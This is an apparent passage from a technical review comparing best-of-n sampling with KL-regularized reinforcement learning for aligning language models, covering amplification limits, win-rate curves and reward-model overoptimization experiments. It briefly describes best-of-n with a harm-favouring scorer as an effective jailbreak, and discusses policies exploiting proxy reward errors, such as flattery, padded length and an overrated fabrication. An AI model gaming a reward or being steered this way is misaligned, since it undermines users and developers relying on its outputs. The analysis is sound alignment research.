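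Thresholding gets a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same number of draws, but best-of-n's win rate is about half a percentage point higher at the same KL divergence, where it takes 2.7 times as many draws. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is better for staying close to the reference model and thresholding is better for raising reward on a fixed compute budget. If the worry is one rare and terrible response, the last column looks better than the first because it has a lower cap at the same KL divergence.

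Thresholding has practical drawbacks, though. The number of draws varies, and with a threshold at the top 1/64, about one prompt in 20 needs more than 192. The right score also differs between prompts, so it has to be calibrated for each one, which best-of-n doesn't require. If an operator uses one fixed score for every prompt, sometimes only one response in a million will pass, and the procedure can then amplify a behaviour a million-fold on that prompt.

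### Where the cap gives little protection

The cap is useful for behaviours much rarer than 1/n, but at a base probability of 1/n it reaches 100% and no longer limits anything. Under best-of-64, a behaviour with a base probability of 1% can reach 47%, and one with a base probability of 5% can reach 96%. If a model flatters the user in one draft out of 20 and the scorer rates flattery highly, nearly every answer chosen from 64 drafts could be flattering. Beirami and colleagues point out that attackers can use a scorer that rates harmful responses highly, which makes best-of-n an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get output that its developers tried to prevent.

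The cap applies to each response, so a rare behaviour can still become likely across many responses. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million and a service returns 100,000 responses, the expected number of occurrences without selection is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 9.5%. If the service uses best-of-64 with a scorer that always ranks the behaviour highest, the expected number rises to 6.4 and the chance of at least one to 99.8%.

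Real services also receive many different prompts, and the n-fold cap applies to each prompt's own probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query produces a given bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The largest probabilities they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast behaviour across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. A behaviour that is one-in-a-million on average could therefore be common on a few prompts, and an n-fold increase may make it nearly certain on those prompts.

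The cap weakens most when an operator uses best-of-n to choose every step an AI agent takes in a task. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and selection can multiply each of these by up to n. Over T steps, selection can therefore make a sequence up to n^T times as likely. With best-of-4 over ten steps, that limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

How close a sequence gets to this limit depends on how likely its steps were. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular steps, each with a probability of 1/4. Without selection, the agent would carry out the plan about once in a million attempts. If the scorer always ranks the harmful step highest, best-of-4 at every step raises the probability of each step to 68% and of the whole plan to about 2%. Best-of-64 at every step makes the plan practically certain. If the operator instead sampled 64 complete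 attempts and picked the best, the plan would appear at most 61 times in a million.

The cap multiplies when selection is repeated within a single response. Best-of-4 over five blocks, the blockwise example from the previous section, has nearly the same KL limit as best-of-64 on the whole response, but it can amplify a rare response by up to 4⁵, or 1,024-fold, which is 16 times the 64-fold cap for best-of-64. The cap also compounds over rounds of training if each new model imitates the best-of-n output of the last.

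Compounding matters only for harms that come from a combination of steps. If an agent makes separate decisions and the harm from each depends on that decision alone, selection raises each expected harm, and their total, by at most a factor of n. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests this could fail for daily stock trading, because correlations between the days can multiply into something worse. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* applies quantilization to a whole policy for a task with many steps, assuming that the unknown penalty adds up over the steps. A computer can then find the best policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

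## Why best-of-n is close to the best possible trade-off

No policy can have a much higher win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The largest possible advantage, at n = 2, is under one percentage point, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows this by calculating the best achievable win rate at every KL divergence and comparing it with best-of-n's. The result assumes that scores are continuous and that the score used for selection also determines which response wins.

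### One family of policies

Best-of-n and KL-regularized RL both reweight the reference model's probabilities by an increasing function of the score:

q(y) = p(y) × f(r(y)) / Z

For ideal KL-regularized RL, f is exp(r/β). For best-of-n, f is u^(n−1), where u is the response's rank among the reference model's responses. Sampling until a response passes a threshold also belongs to the family, with f equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

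Since a response of rank u beats a fresh draw with probability u, a policy's win rate is just the average rank of its responses. Finding the highest win rate at a given KL divergence is therefore the same problem as KL-regularized RL with the rank as the reward. The solution derived in the first section applies directly, and the optimal weight is

exp(c × u)

where c is 1/β. A larger c means a higher win rate and a larger divergence. That derivation placed no restriction on q, so the solution is optimal among all possible distributions over responses, including any that training could produce.

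### The two curves

Since ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference model, both quantities follow from simple integrals. For the optimal policy they are

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL = c × (win rate) − ln((e^c − 1)/c).

Eliminating n from the formulas for best-of-n's KL divergence and win rate w gives its curve as a single equation:

KL = ln(w/(1 − w)) + 1/w − 2.

For example, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.636 nats and a win rate of 80%. The optimal policy has the same KL divergence at c ≈ 4.917, where e^c is about 136.6. Its win rate is 136.6/135.6 − 1/4.917, or 80.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of n and adds the threshold policy with the same KL divergence.

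| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Optimal win rate | Threshold win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.67% | 67.59% | 58.78% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.00% | 80.40% | 73.54% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.89% | 88.97% | 85.01% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% | 92.02% |

The threshold column shows that some sensible ways of favouring high scores do worse. Best-of-n does well because its weights are nearly exponential near the top of the ranking, where almost all of its output comes from as n grows. The logarithm of u^(n−1) is (n − 1) × ln u, and near the top ln u is approximately u − 1, so the weight is close to a constant times exp((n − 1) × u).

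The two policies differ more at the extremes. At 0.636 nats, the optimal policy makes the very best responses 4.95 times as likely as they are under the base model, compared with 4 times for best-of-4. It also keeps the very worst responses at about 4% of their original frequency, while best-of-4 almost eliminates them. For large n, the optimal policy amplifies the top responses by a factor of about n + 1, slightly more than best-of-n's maximum of n.

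Neither curve depends on the model, the prompt or the scorer. Even if the model writes gibberish, best-of-4 would beat a single draw from it 80% of the time, as long as the scorer never gives two responses the same score. By itself, a high win rate at a low KL divergence therefore shows only that the selected responses outrank the reference model's typical ones, not that the model was well behaved.

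### An example with three responses

Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the reference model has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. If ties count as half a win, the responses' win rates against a fresh draw from the model are 15%, 60% and 95%.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 | 50% |
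| Best-of-4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% | 0.445 | 71.7% |
| Optimal policy | 4.1% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 0.445 | 72.4% |

The optimal policy returns the worst response five times as often as best-of-4 does, but compensates by returning the best response more often. An operator who cared mainly about avoiding the worst response would prefer best-of-4, even though its win rate is 0.8 points lower. Beirami and colleagues plotted the whole range of policies for this example and also found that the distributions can be quite different while the trade-off curves nearly coincide.

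They also conjecture that best-of-n on a discrete model can never rise above the continuous curve given earlier. In this example, the curve reaches about 75% at 0.445 nats. Best-of-n falls well short of that, but the optimal policy falls short by almost as much.

### If the aim is average reward

Win rate doesn't measure how much better the winning response is. Gui and colleagues defend it by arguing that preference judgments determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation. If people always choose the higher-reward response, squaring or exponentiating a positive reward would not change their choices. It would change the average reward but not the ranks.

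This argument is weaker if choices are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because the frequency of each choice then reflects the size of the difference. Gui and colleagues also accept that win rate is the wrong target when rewards have an absolute scale. For example, if the scorer measures money lost or patients harmed, a policy with many narrow wins and a few enormous losses could be bad.

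Mroueh gives a limit on average reward that applies to every method. Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then any policy's gain in average reward over the reference model is at most

σ × √(2 × KL).

The proof uses the standard inequality that, for any positive λ, λ times the gain is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(λ × (r − mean reward)). For sub-Gaussian rewards, that logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that minimizes the bound gives the formula.

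A better algorithm can't exceed this limit. Mroueh notes that the only way to raise it is to start from a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails, such as one that occasionally writes something exceptionally good. Heavier tails add a term proportional to the KL divergence to the limit, and with the very heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues studied, there is no limit.

If scores are exactly normal, ideal KL-regularized RL reaches Mroueh's limit, but best-of-n doesn't. At 3.17 nats, the RL policy improves average reward by 2.52 standard deviations and best-of-64 improves it by 2.34, or 93% as much. Best-of-64 has the higher win rate, 98.5% compared with 96.3% for the RL policy, because each method does better on the measure it implicitly maximizes.

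The gap in average reward can be larger across many prompts. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half. RL with a single β diverges nine times as much from the base model on the second half, where there is more reward to gain, while best-of-64 diverges equally on every prompt. At the same average divergence of 3.17 nats, best-of-64 gets only about 83% of the ideal RL policy's gain.

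*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, for continuous scores, best-of-n and KL-regularized RL give identical policies exactly when the reward has a maximum and the amount by which responses fall short of it follows an exponential distribution. In that case, the matching β is s/(n − 1), where s is the average shortfall, and best-of-n has the highest possible average reward for its KL divergence. For other score distributions, the match is approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation under strong assumptions, in which the matching β falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 ln n).

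### Long responses

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n approaches the ideal RL policy as responses get longer. They assume that a response consists of m tokens drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that its reward is the sum of a separate reward for each token. They let the number of samples grow as e^(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token.

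Under these assumptions, only the token frequencies in a response matter. A response whose frequencies differ from the model's own by a KL divergence of d appears with probability about e^(−md). Among e^(mδ) samples, we should therefore find nearly every frequency profile with d below δ and almost none with d above it. Best-of-n picks the highest-reward profile within that limit, and KL-constrained RL has the same objective. Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the best-of-n and KL-constrained RL policies, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

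This result is weaker than it may sound, because the total divergence could still grow with length, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The number of samples also becomes impractical if the budget per token stays fixed. At 0.03 nats per token, a 100-token response needs about 20 samples and a 1,000-token response about 10 trillion.

The assumptions are also unrealistic, since each token in real text depends on the tokens before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* allows each token to depend on a fixed window of earlier ones and reaches the same conclusion. But it still assumes that the reward is a sum of local terms, which could describe a penalty for repetition but not a judgment of whether an argument is coherent.

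Mroueh bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the corresponding RL policy for finite n, but the bound can be far too loose to be useful. If scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the bound for best-of-2 is roughly 900 nats, while the true divergence is about 0.28 nats.

Best-of-n looks closer to optimal in simulations than in the proofs. Yang and colleagues generated random models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outputs and compared best-of-n with the optimal RL policy for every n up to 1,000. The divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 nats. In models with fewer than 10 possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

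### Changes that KL divergence misses

All these results use KL divergence to measure how much the model has changed. Developers want to improve one quality, such as helpfulness, without disturbing others, and a small divergence is supposed to ensure this. But KL divergence depends only on how the probabilities of responses change, not on what the responses contain.

Suppose half of a model's responses are 50 tokens long and half are 250. A policy that returns only the long ones raises the average length from 150 tokens to 250, and one that returns only the short ones cuts it to 50. Either policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model, well below that of best-of-64, yet users would notice the change immediately.

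Gui and colleagues found a similar problem in trained models. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferred responses from a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, and used the result as the reference model. They then trained it further with several methods, including direct preference optimization (DPO), the related method IPO, and their own method for imitating best-of-8. They used an existing reward model to label the preferences and determine the win rates.

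Some DPO and IPO models with win rates similar to those of the imitation method wrote responses nearly twice as long on average. The estimated KL divergences didn't reflect these differences in length. One prompt, for example, asked for a list of dirty words. The model trained to imitate best-of-8 declined in one short sentence, while an IPO model with a similar win rate, about 85%, wrote a rambling paragraph of apology and explanation.

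Part of the problem may be that the divergence estimates come from a limited sample of an enormous space of possible responses. Gui and colleagues point out that training against such an estimate can exploit its errors, so that the measured divergence stays low while the model changes a great deal. Best-of-n avoids this because it never estimates or optimizes the divergence. However, it will still return longer responses if longer responses score higher.

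### What this leaves for reinforcement learning

A model trained with RL is also a distribution over responses, so the optimal curve limits it too. At the same KL divergence as best-of-64, its win rate could exceed best-of-64's by at most about 0.0002 percentage points. If an experiment shows RL clearly ahead at the same divergence, the explanation must be something the theorem leaves out. The divergence estimate may be wrong, the judge may use a different score from the one both methods optimized, or the prompts may have so few plausible answers that the usual formula overstates best-of-n's divergence.

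RL can fall behind by much more. This may be partly because RL normally maximizes average reward rather than rank. In the example with normally distributed scores, this difference alone lowers a perfectly trained policy's win rate by 2.2 points at 3.17 nats. Gui and colleagues note that replacing the reward with a suitable increasing function of it makes the ideal RL policy essentially the same as best-of-n.

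A larger shortfall points to imperfect training. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy has the same KL divergence from the reference model as the optimal policy, its divergence from the optimal policy equals its shortfall in reward divided by β. With rank as the reward, this divergence is c times the shortfall in win rate, and c is about 65 at the divergence of best-of-64. A trained model with a 90% win rate at 3.17 nats would therefore be 5.5 nats from the optimal policy, farther than it is from the reference model.

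## Experiments comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

In experiments from 2020 to 2026, best-of-n has usually scored higher than reinforcement learning (RL) at the same KL divergence from the reference model. When both methods reach the same reward-model score, their responses are of about the same quality, although RL can reach a higher peak quality. RL does better when each method may generate only one response per prompt, because best-of-1 is just the reference model.

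Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for RL training. Lambert considers such comparisons valid in some contexts, even though best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, because we can measure KL divergence for both methods. Most of the experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that changes a model through many small updates.

### Human judges

In an early test with human judges, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (*WebGPT*, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser. They first trained the models to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, and used the resulting imitation model as the reference model for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They then trained a reward model of the same size on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers.

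With 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Picking the best of several answers from the PPO-trained model did little better than doing the same with the imitation model.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n did better than RL. It uses more computation on each question. The web is also unpredictable, so it helps to visit many more sites and judge afterwards which attempt went well. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and best-of-n, which may have made it easier for RL to exploit. RL also needs hyperparameter tuning, unlike best-of-n. They suggest that combining the two methods added so little because both optimize the same flawed reward model,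 and because RL makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n less to choose from.

Tuning the imitation model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap the team had first seen between it and RL, so a poorly tuned baseline would have exaggerated RL's advantage.

Best-of-64 would beat a single draw 98.5% of the time according to the reward model's scores (64/65, assuming no ties), but people preferred it 68% of the time. Much of the gap could come from the noise in human choices that the Bradley-Terry model describes. If the scores of the possible answers to a question were normally distributed with a standard deviation of a third of a point, people would prefer the best of 64 only about 68% of the time even with a perfect reward model. The 68% figure is therefore not evidence of a bad reward model, and a second reward model trained on separate data predicted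 the human preferences well.

A win rate also drops when the judge is another reward model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a Google language model, to summarize Reddit posts, then applied best-of-n with up to 64 samples. They used a larger reward model to judge the results. When they selected summaries with one smaller reward model, the larger one scored those summaries above the reference model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% if the five shared the same pretraining and 90% if each was pretrained separately.

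Those five separately pretrained models differed only in their random seeds, yet any two would pick different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the scorers, so even these win rates may be too high.

### The gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Using human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human labelers with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n or PPO and tracked the gold score. The reference model was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human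 demonstrations.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept going up. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The gold score is zero for the reference model. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) with a gold score of a²/(4b), and RL peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) with a gold score of b × e^(a/b − 1).

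With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. At 16 nats, the gain would fall to zero.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using only data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve accurately predicted the gold scores when they later ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The RL curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to that point. They tried alternatives with a finite slope, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

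Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences, and optimizing them achieved little.

The curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it returned an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it returned an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and here it gave the pothole answer a slightly higher score than the sponge.

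### Equal KL divergence

As KL divergence increases, the gold score rises and later falls more slowly under RL than under best-of-n. Divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, while in RL it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each update starts from the previous policy and moves farther from the initial one.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-reward set-up with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their reference model was a fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, which is 8.4 nats by the formula, and plotted PPO runs out to 150 nats. Best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁵ samples to reach 150 nats, so we can compare the two methods at equal divergence only over a small part of RL's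 range.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking one method but not for comparing the amount of optimization between methods. Changes that have nothing to do with the reward still add to a model's divergence. For example, suppose the reference model opens 5% of its answers with "Great question", and the RL-trained model opens every answer that way. This adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which is nearly the whole divergence of best-of-64, even if the phrase has no effect on the reward. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding very little divergence.

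The main RL runs in that paper also had no KL penalty, so the training objective did not directly discourage divergence. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty's effect on the gold score was similar to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their hyperparameters.

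Their objection is about how to measure how much each method has optimized the reward. It makes sense to count unnecessary changes against a method if the aim is to preserve the model's other abilities. Later papers have continued to compare methods at equal KL divergence.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compared best-of-n with PPO and with versions of DPO and IPO that trained on fresh samples. The reference model was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model that they describe as a pretrained language model. They varied each method's strength to get results at different divergences below 10 nats.

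In one experiment, the reward was response length alone, so errors in a proxy reward could not affect the results. Best-of-n gave longer responses than PPO, DPO or IPO at the same KL divergence. Blockwise selection, which picks the best continuation every few tokens, gave nearly the same length and divergence with six candidates per block as best-of-50. This fits the formula, which limits divergence to 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats per block for best-of-6, so about three blocks reach the same limit.

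In the next experiment, a reward model trained on human preferences scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, acted as judge. Best-of-n had the highest win rates at a given divergence. Blockwise selection came second, well ahead of PPO and IPO. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n again beat blockwise selection, which beat IPO.

Blockwise selection probably performed worse because it has to judge unfinished responses. When Mudgal and colleagues tested its scorer on complete responses, it agreed with human preferences about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the full reward model. They used the upper-bound formula for best-of-n's divergence, so any error in the formula made best-of-n look worse than it was.

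A comparison from 2026 adds the theoretical limit itself. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain in average reward from ideal KL-regularized RL. With p for the reference model and q for the ideal policy, it is

gain = β × [KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q)].

This follows from the solution in the first section, by which ln(q(y)/p(y)) equals r(y)/β minus a constant. If we average both sides over q and subtract their averages over p, the constant cancels. The left side becomes the sum of the two divergences, and the right side becomes the gain divided by β. In the two-outcome model with β at about 0.369, the divergences are 0.459 and 0.725 nats. Multiplying their sum by β gives a gain of 0.4375, which matches the rise in the probability of the good response from 1/2 to 15/16.

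Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit for a real model by drawing 10,000 responses per prompt from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). This predicts the reward and divergence of an ideal RL policy without training one. They repeated the calculation for many values of β.

The experiments compared four methods against this limit: best-of-n, PPO, DPO and GRPO, a newer RL algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. One task was summarizing Reddit posts with a fine-tuned Pythia model of 1 billion parameters. The other was responding safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful text, with Zephyr-7B as the reference model. In each task, the reward model used for optimization also scored the results.

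Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit for every n up to 10,000. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it at every divergence tested, even though Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried many hyperparameter settings and reported the best run for each. DPO was at some disadvantage because it learns from preference pairs, without the reward model's scores.

Their result matters because best-of-n can fall short on average reward, as the example with normally distributed scores showed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that average reward is the better measure for safety. A response that opens with a refusal and then gives malicious instructions is still unsafe, even though it might beat one that gives them immediately.

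The agreement at high divergence is weak evidence that best-of-n is near the true limit. An estimate from 10,000 samples can't exceed the highest score among them, and best-of-10,000 returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples. The estimated limit and best-of-n's score would therefore be close even if rarer and better responses existed. The comparison is more informative at lower n, where 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the limit well.

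Ideal RL would reach the limit, so the shortfall must come from training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that RL may use too few samples per prompt, or that the reward may be badly calibrated, but they did not test either explanation.

### Equal proxy reward

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues also compared the methods at the same average reward model score, raising n for best-of-n and lowering the KL penalty for PPO. Human labelers judged the summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, but PPO was farther from the supervised reference model in KL divergence. They mention this result only briefly and don't show the data.

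Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with gold scores. The gold-score curves for best-of-n and RL look far more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL divergence. This suggests that a method's gain in real quality depends mainly on how far it has raised the proxy score, and less on how it did so.

The match is not exact. RL initially needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. The higher peak is RL's clearest advantage in these experiments, because no choice of n would have matched the best RL checkpoint. To benefit from it, a developer has to stop training near the peak, which requires some measure of quality other than the proxy.

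In an experiment with an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to compare human-written summaries with summaries from PPO policies trained at several KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries, but strong optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

Best-of-n can also over-optimize the measure used to score samples. Stiennon and colleagues used it with up to 2,048 samples to optimize ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human ratings peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, than when the team scored samples with its reward models.

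Coste and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models could prevent this decline. They trained five proxies with different random seeds and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They also ran a version with 25% of the training labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With the combined scores, best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples, with or without the flipped labels. Its final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single proxy, or up to about 75% higher with the flipped labels.

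PPO needed a small KL penalty as well, with a coefficient of 0.01. With a single proxy and flipped labels, stopping the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with reward models trained on human preferences. Under RL, scores from the larger reward model sometimes fell while the training objective was still improving. Using five separately pretrained reward models made this rarer but did not prevent the policy from exploiting errors that all five shared. After RL, about half of the model's answers on a dialogue task were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length.

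Eisenstein and colleagues' RL runs reached much larger divergences than their best-of-n runs, so these failures don't show that RL is more prone to exploitation than best-of-n at the same strength. They used at most 32 samples for dialogue and 64 for the Reddit summaries, which limits the divergence of best-of-n to 2.5 and 3.2 nats.

### Equal compute

Best-of-64 generates 64 responses for every answer, while an RL-trained model generates one. When the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT models each generated only one response per question, people preferred the RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also note that RL gave some benefit when computation per answer was more limited.

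An operator with more computation available can draw more samples or use a bigger model. Nakano and colleagues found that selecting among several samples was usually worthwhile, but that drawing too many was inefficient. The efficient combinations they chose were 4 samples from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion, and 64 from one with 175 billion.

RL also requires compute for training. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model with RL. For comparison, Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts, or about 42 GPU-minutes per prompt.

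We can use these figures to estimate roughly when RL starts to take less compute than best-of-n. The model in the second project had 1.4 billion parameters. If compute per response is proportional to model size, 320 GPU-days would be enough to generate and score about 29 million responses from the larger model, which would answer some 450,000 prompts with best-of-64. The hardware and response lengths were different, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. Even so, a busy service would soon handle enough prompts for RL to take less compute, while someone with a few thousand prompts would do better with best-of-n.

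Training can also reduce the number of samples needed. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a DPO-trained model. At a KL divergence of 5 nats from the base model, the combination with 8 candidates per block did about as well as blockwise selection alone with 32. DPO accounted for about half of that divergence.

On the same paper's length task, blockwise selection with 4, 8 or 16 candidates outperformed best-of-n applied to a DPO-trained model with the same number of samples per answer, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the two methods did equally well when both used four samples from a DPO-trained model.

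In principle, one draw from an RL-trained model could replace nearly all of best-of-n's extra computation. Since the ideal RL policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, its average reward can fall below best-of-n's by at most

β × (ln n − (n − 1)/n).

If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, and β is 0.01, a single draw from the ideal policy would be correct at most 3.2 percentage points less often than best-of-64. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, but *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a related bound for a trained policy, again with rewards between 0 and 1. That bound adds a term proportional to the remaining training loss, so it guarantees a small gap only if that loss is small.

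Nakano and colleagues had suggested adapting RL to models that will later be used with best-of-n. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) takes up this idea and trains a model to maximize the quality of the best of k responses rather than the average quality. This could avoid the problem in WebGPT, where ordinary RL made the answers less varied and so less useful for selection.

### Model size

The largest model in any of these comparisons, WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter model, dates from 2021. The 2026 experiments used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their results may not hold for current frontier models, which are far larger and get much more RL training, often on tasks with checkable answers.

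Gao and colleagues compared reference models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. If this trend continued, either method would add less to better reference models. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small by current standards.

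## What happens when the score is an imperfect guide

A larger n makes the samples more likely to include a very good response, but also more likely to include one the scorer badly overrates. Best-of-n returns whichever response scores highest, so once the harm from overrated responses outgrows the gain from better ones, more sampling makes the output worse. Gao and colleagues saw this when their gold scores peaked and then fell.

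### Coverage, error and regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much quality best-of-n can lose in this way. They compare best-of-n with a policy one would like to match, such as one that gives only good responses. The regret is that policy's average true reward minus that of best-of-n. Their upper limit on the regret depends on two quantities.

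The reward-model error, δ, is the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true reward over ordinary draws from the reference model. The coverage coefficient, C, is the ratio of a response's probability under the desired policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the desired policy's responses. A large C means poor coverage. If the desired policy keeps only the best tenth of what the reference model writes, each remaining response becomes ten times as likely, so C is 10.

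If rewards lie between 0 and R, and n is at least a few times C × ln(R/δ), the regret is at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/δ)/n + √n × δ.

The first term is the loss from not finding good responses, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the loss from relying on an imperfect score, and we can derive it from the n-fold cap. The squared error of a score is never negative, so best-of-n can raise its average by at most a factor of n, from δ² to nδ². The root-mean-square score error on the responses it returns is therefore at most √n × δ.

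The √n curve describes the worst scorer for each n. That scorer changes with n, so no single scorer has to follow the curve. In a bad case for a given n, a set of responses with total probability 1/n is worse than the rest by √n × δ, but the scorer rates these responses very slightly above the rest. The average squared error is still about δ², but best-of-n returns one of these responses about 63% of the time.

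With the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret is proportional to δ^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better than this in general. They also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about √C × δ/4. The gap between these two bounds is large when δ is small. If δ is 0.001, for example, δ^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large as δ.

Best-of-n does much better when the desired policy raises no response's probability by more than a modest factor. The first term then shrinks exponentially with n, and a well-chosen n brings the regret within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. This covers questions with right and wrong answers, where the desired policy just discards the wrong ones. Best-of-n has trouble when the desired policy makes a few responses enormously more likely, even if the average ratio C is small.

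### A rare response that takes over

Suppose a model gives three kinds of response to a prompt. Poor ones have a true reward of 0 and good ones 0.9, and the scorer rates both correctly. One response in a thousand is a polished fabrication with a true reward of 0, which the scorer rates at 1. The average squared error is only 0.001, so δ is about 0.032.

| n | Poor | Good | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
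| 1 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 34.3% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 18.2% | 80.2% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 93.7% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 0.0% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.0% | 35.9% | 64.1% |

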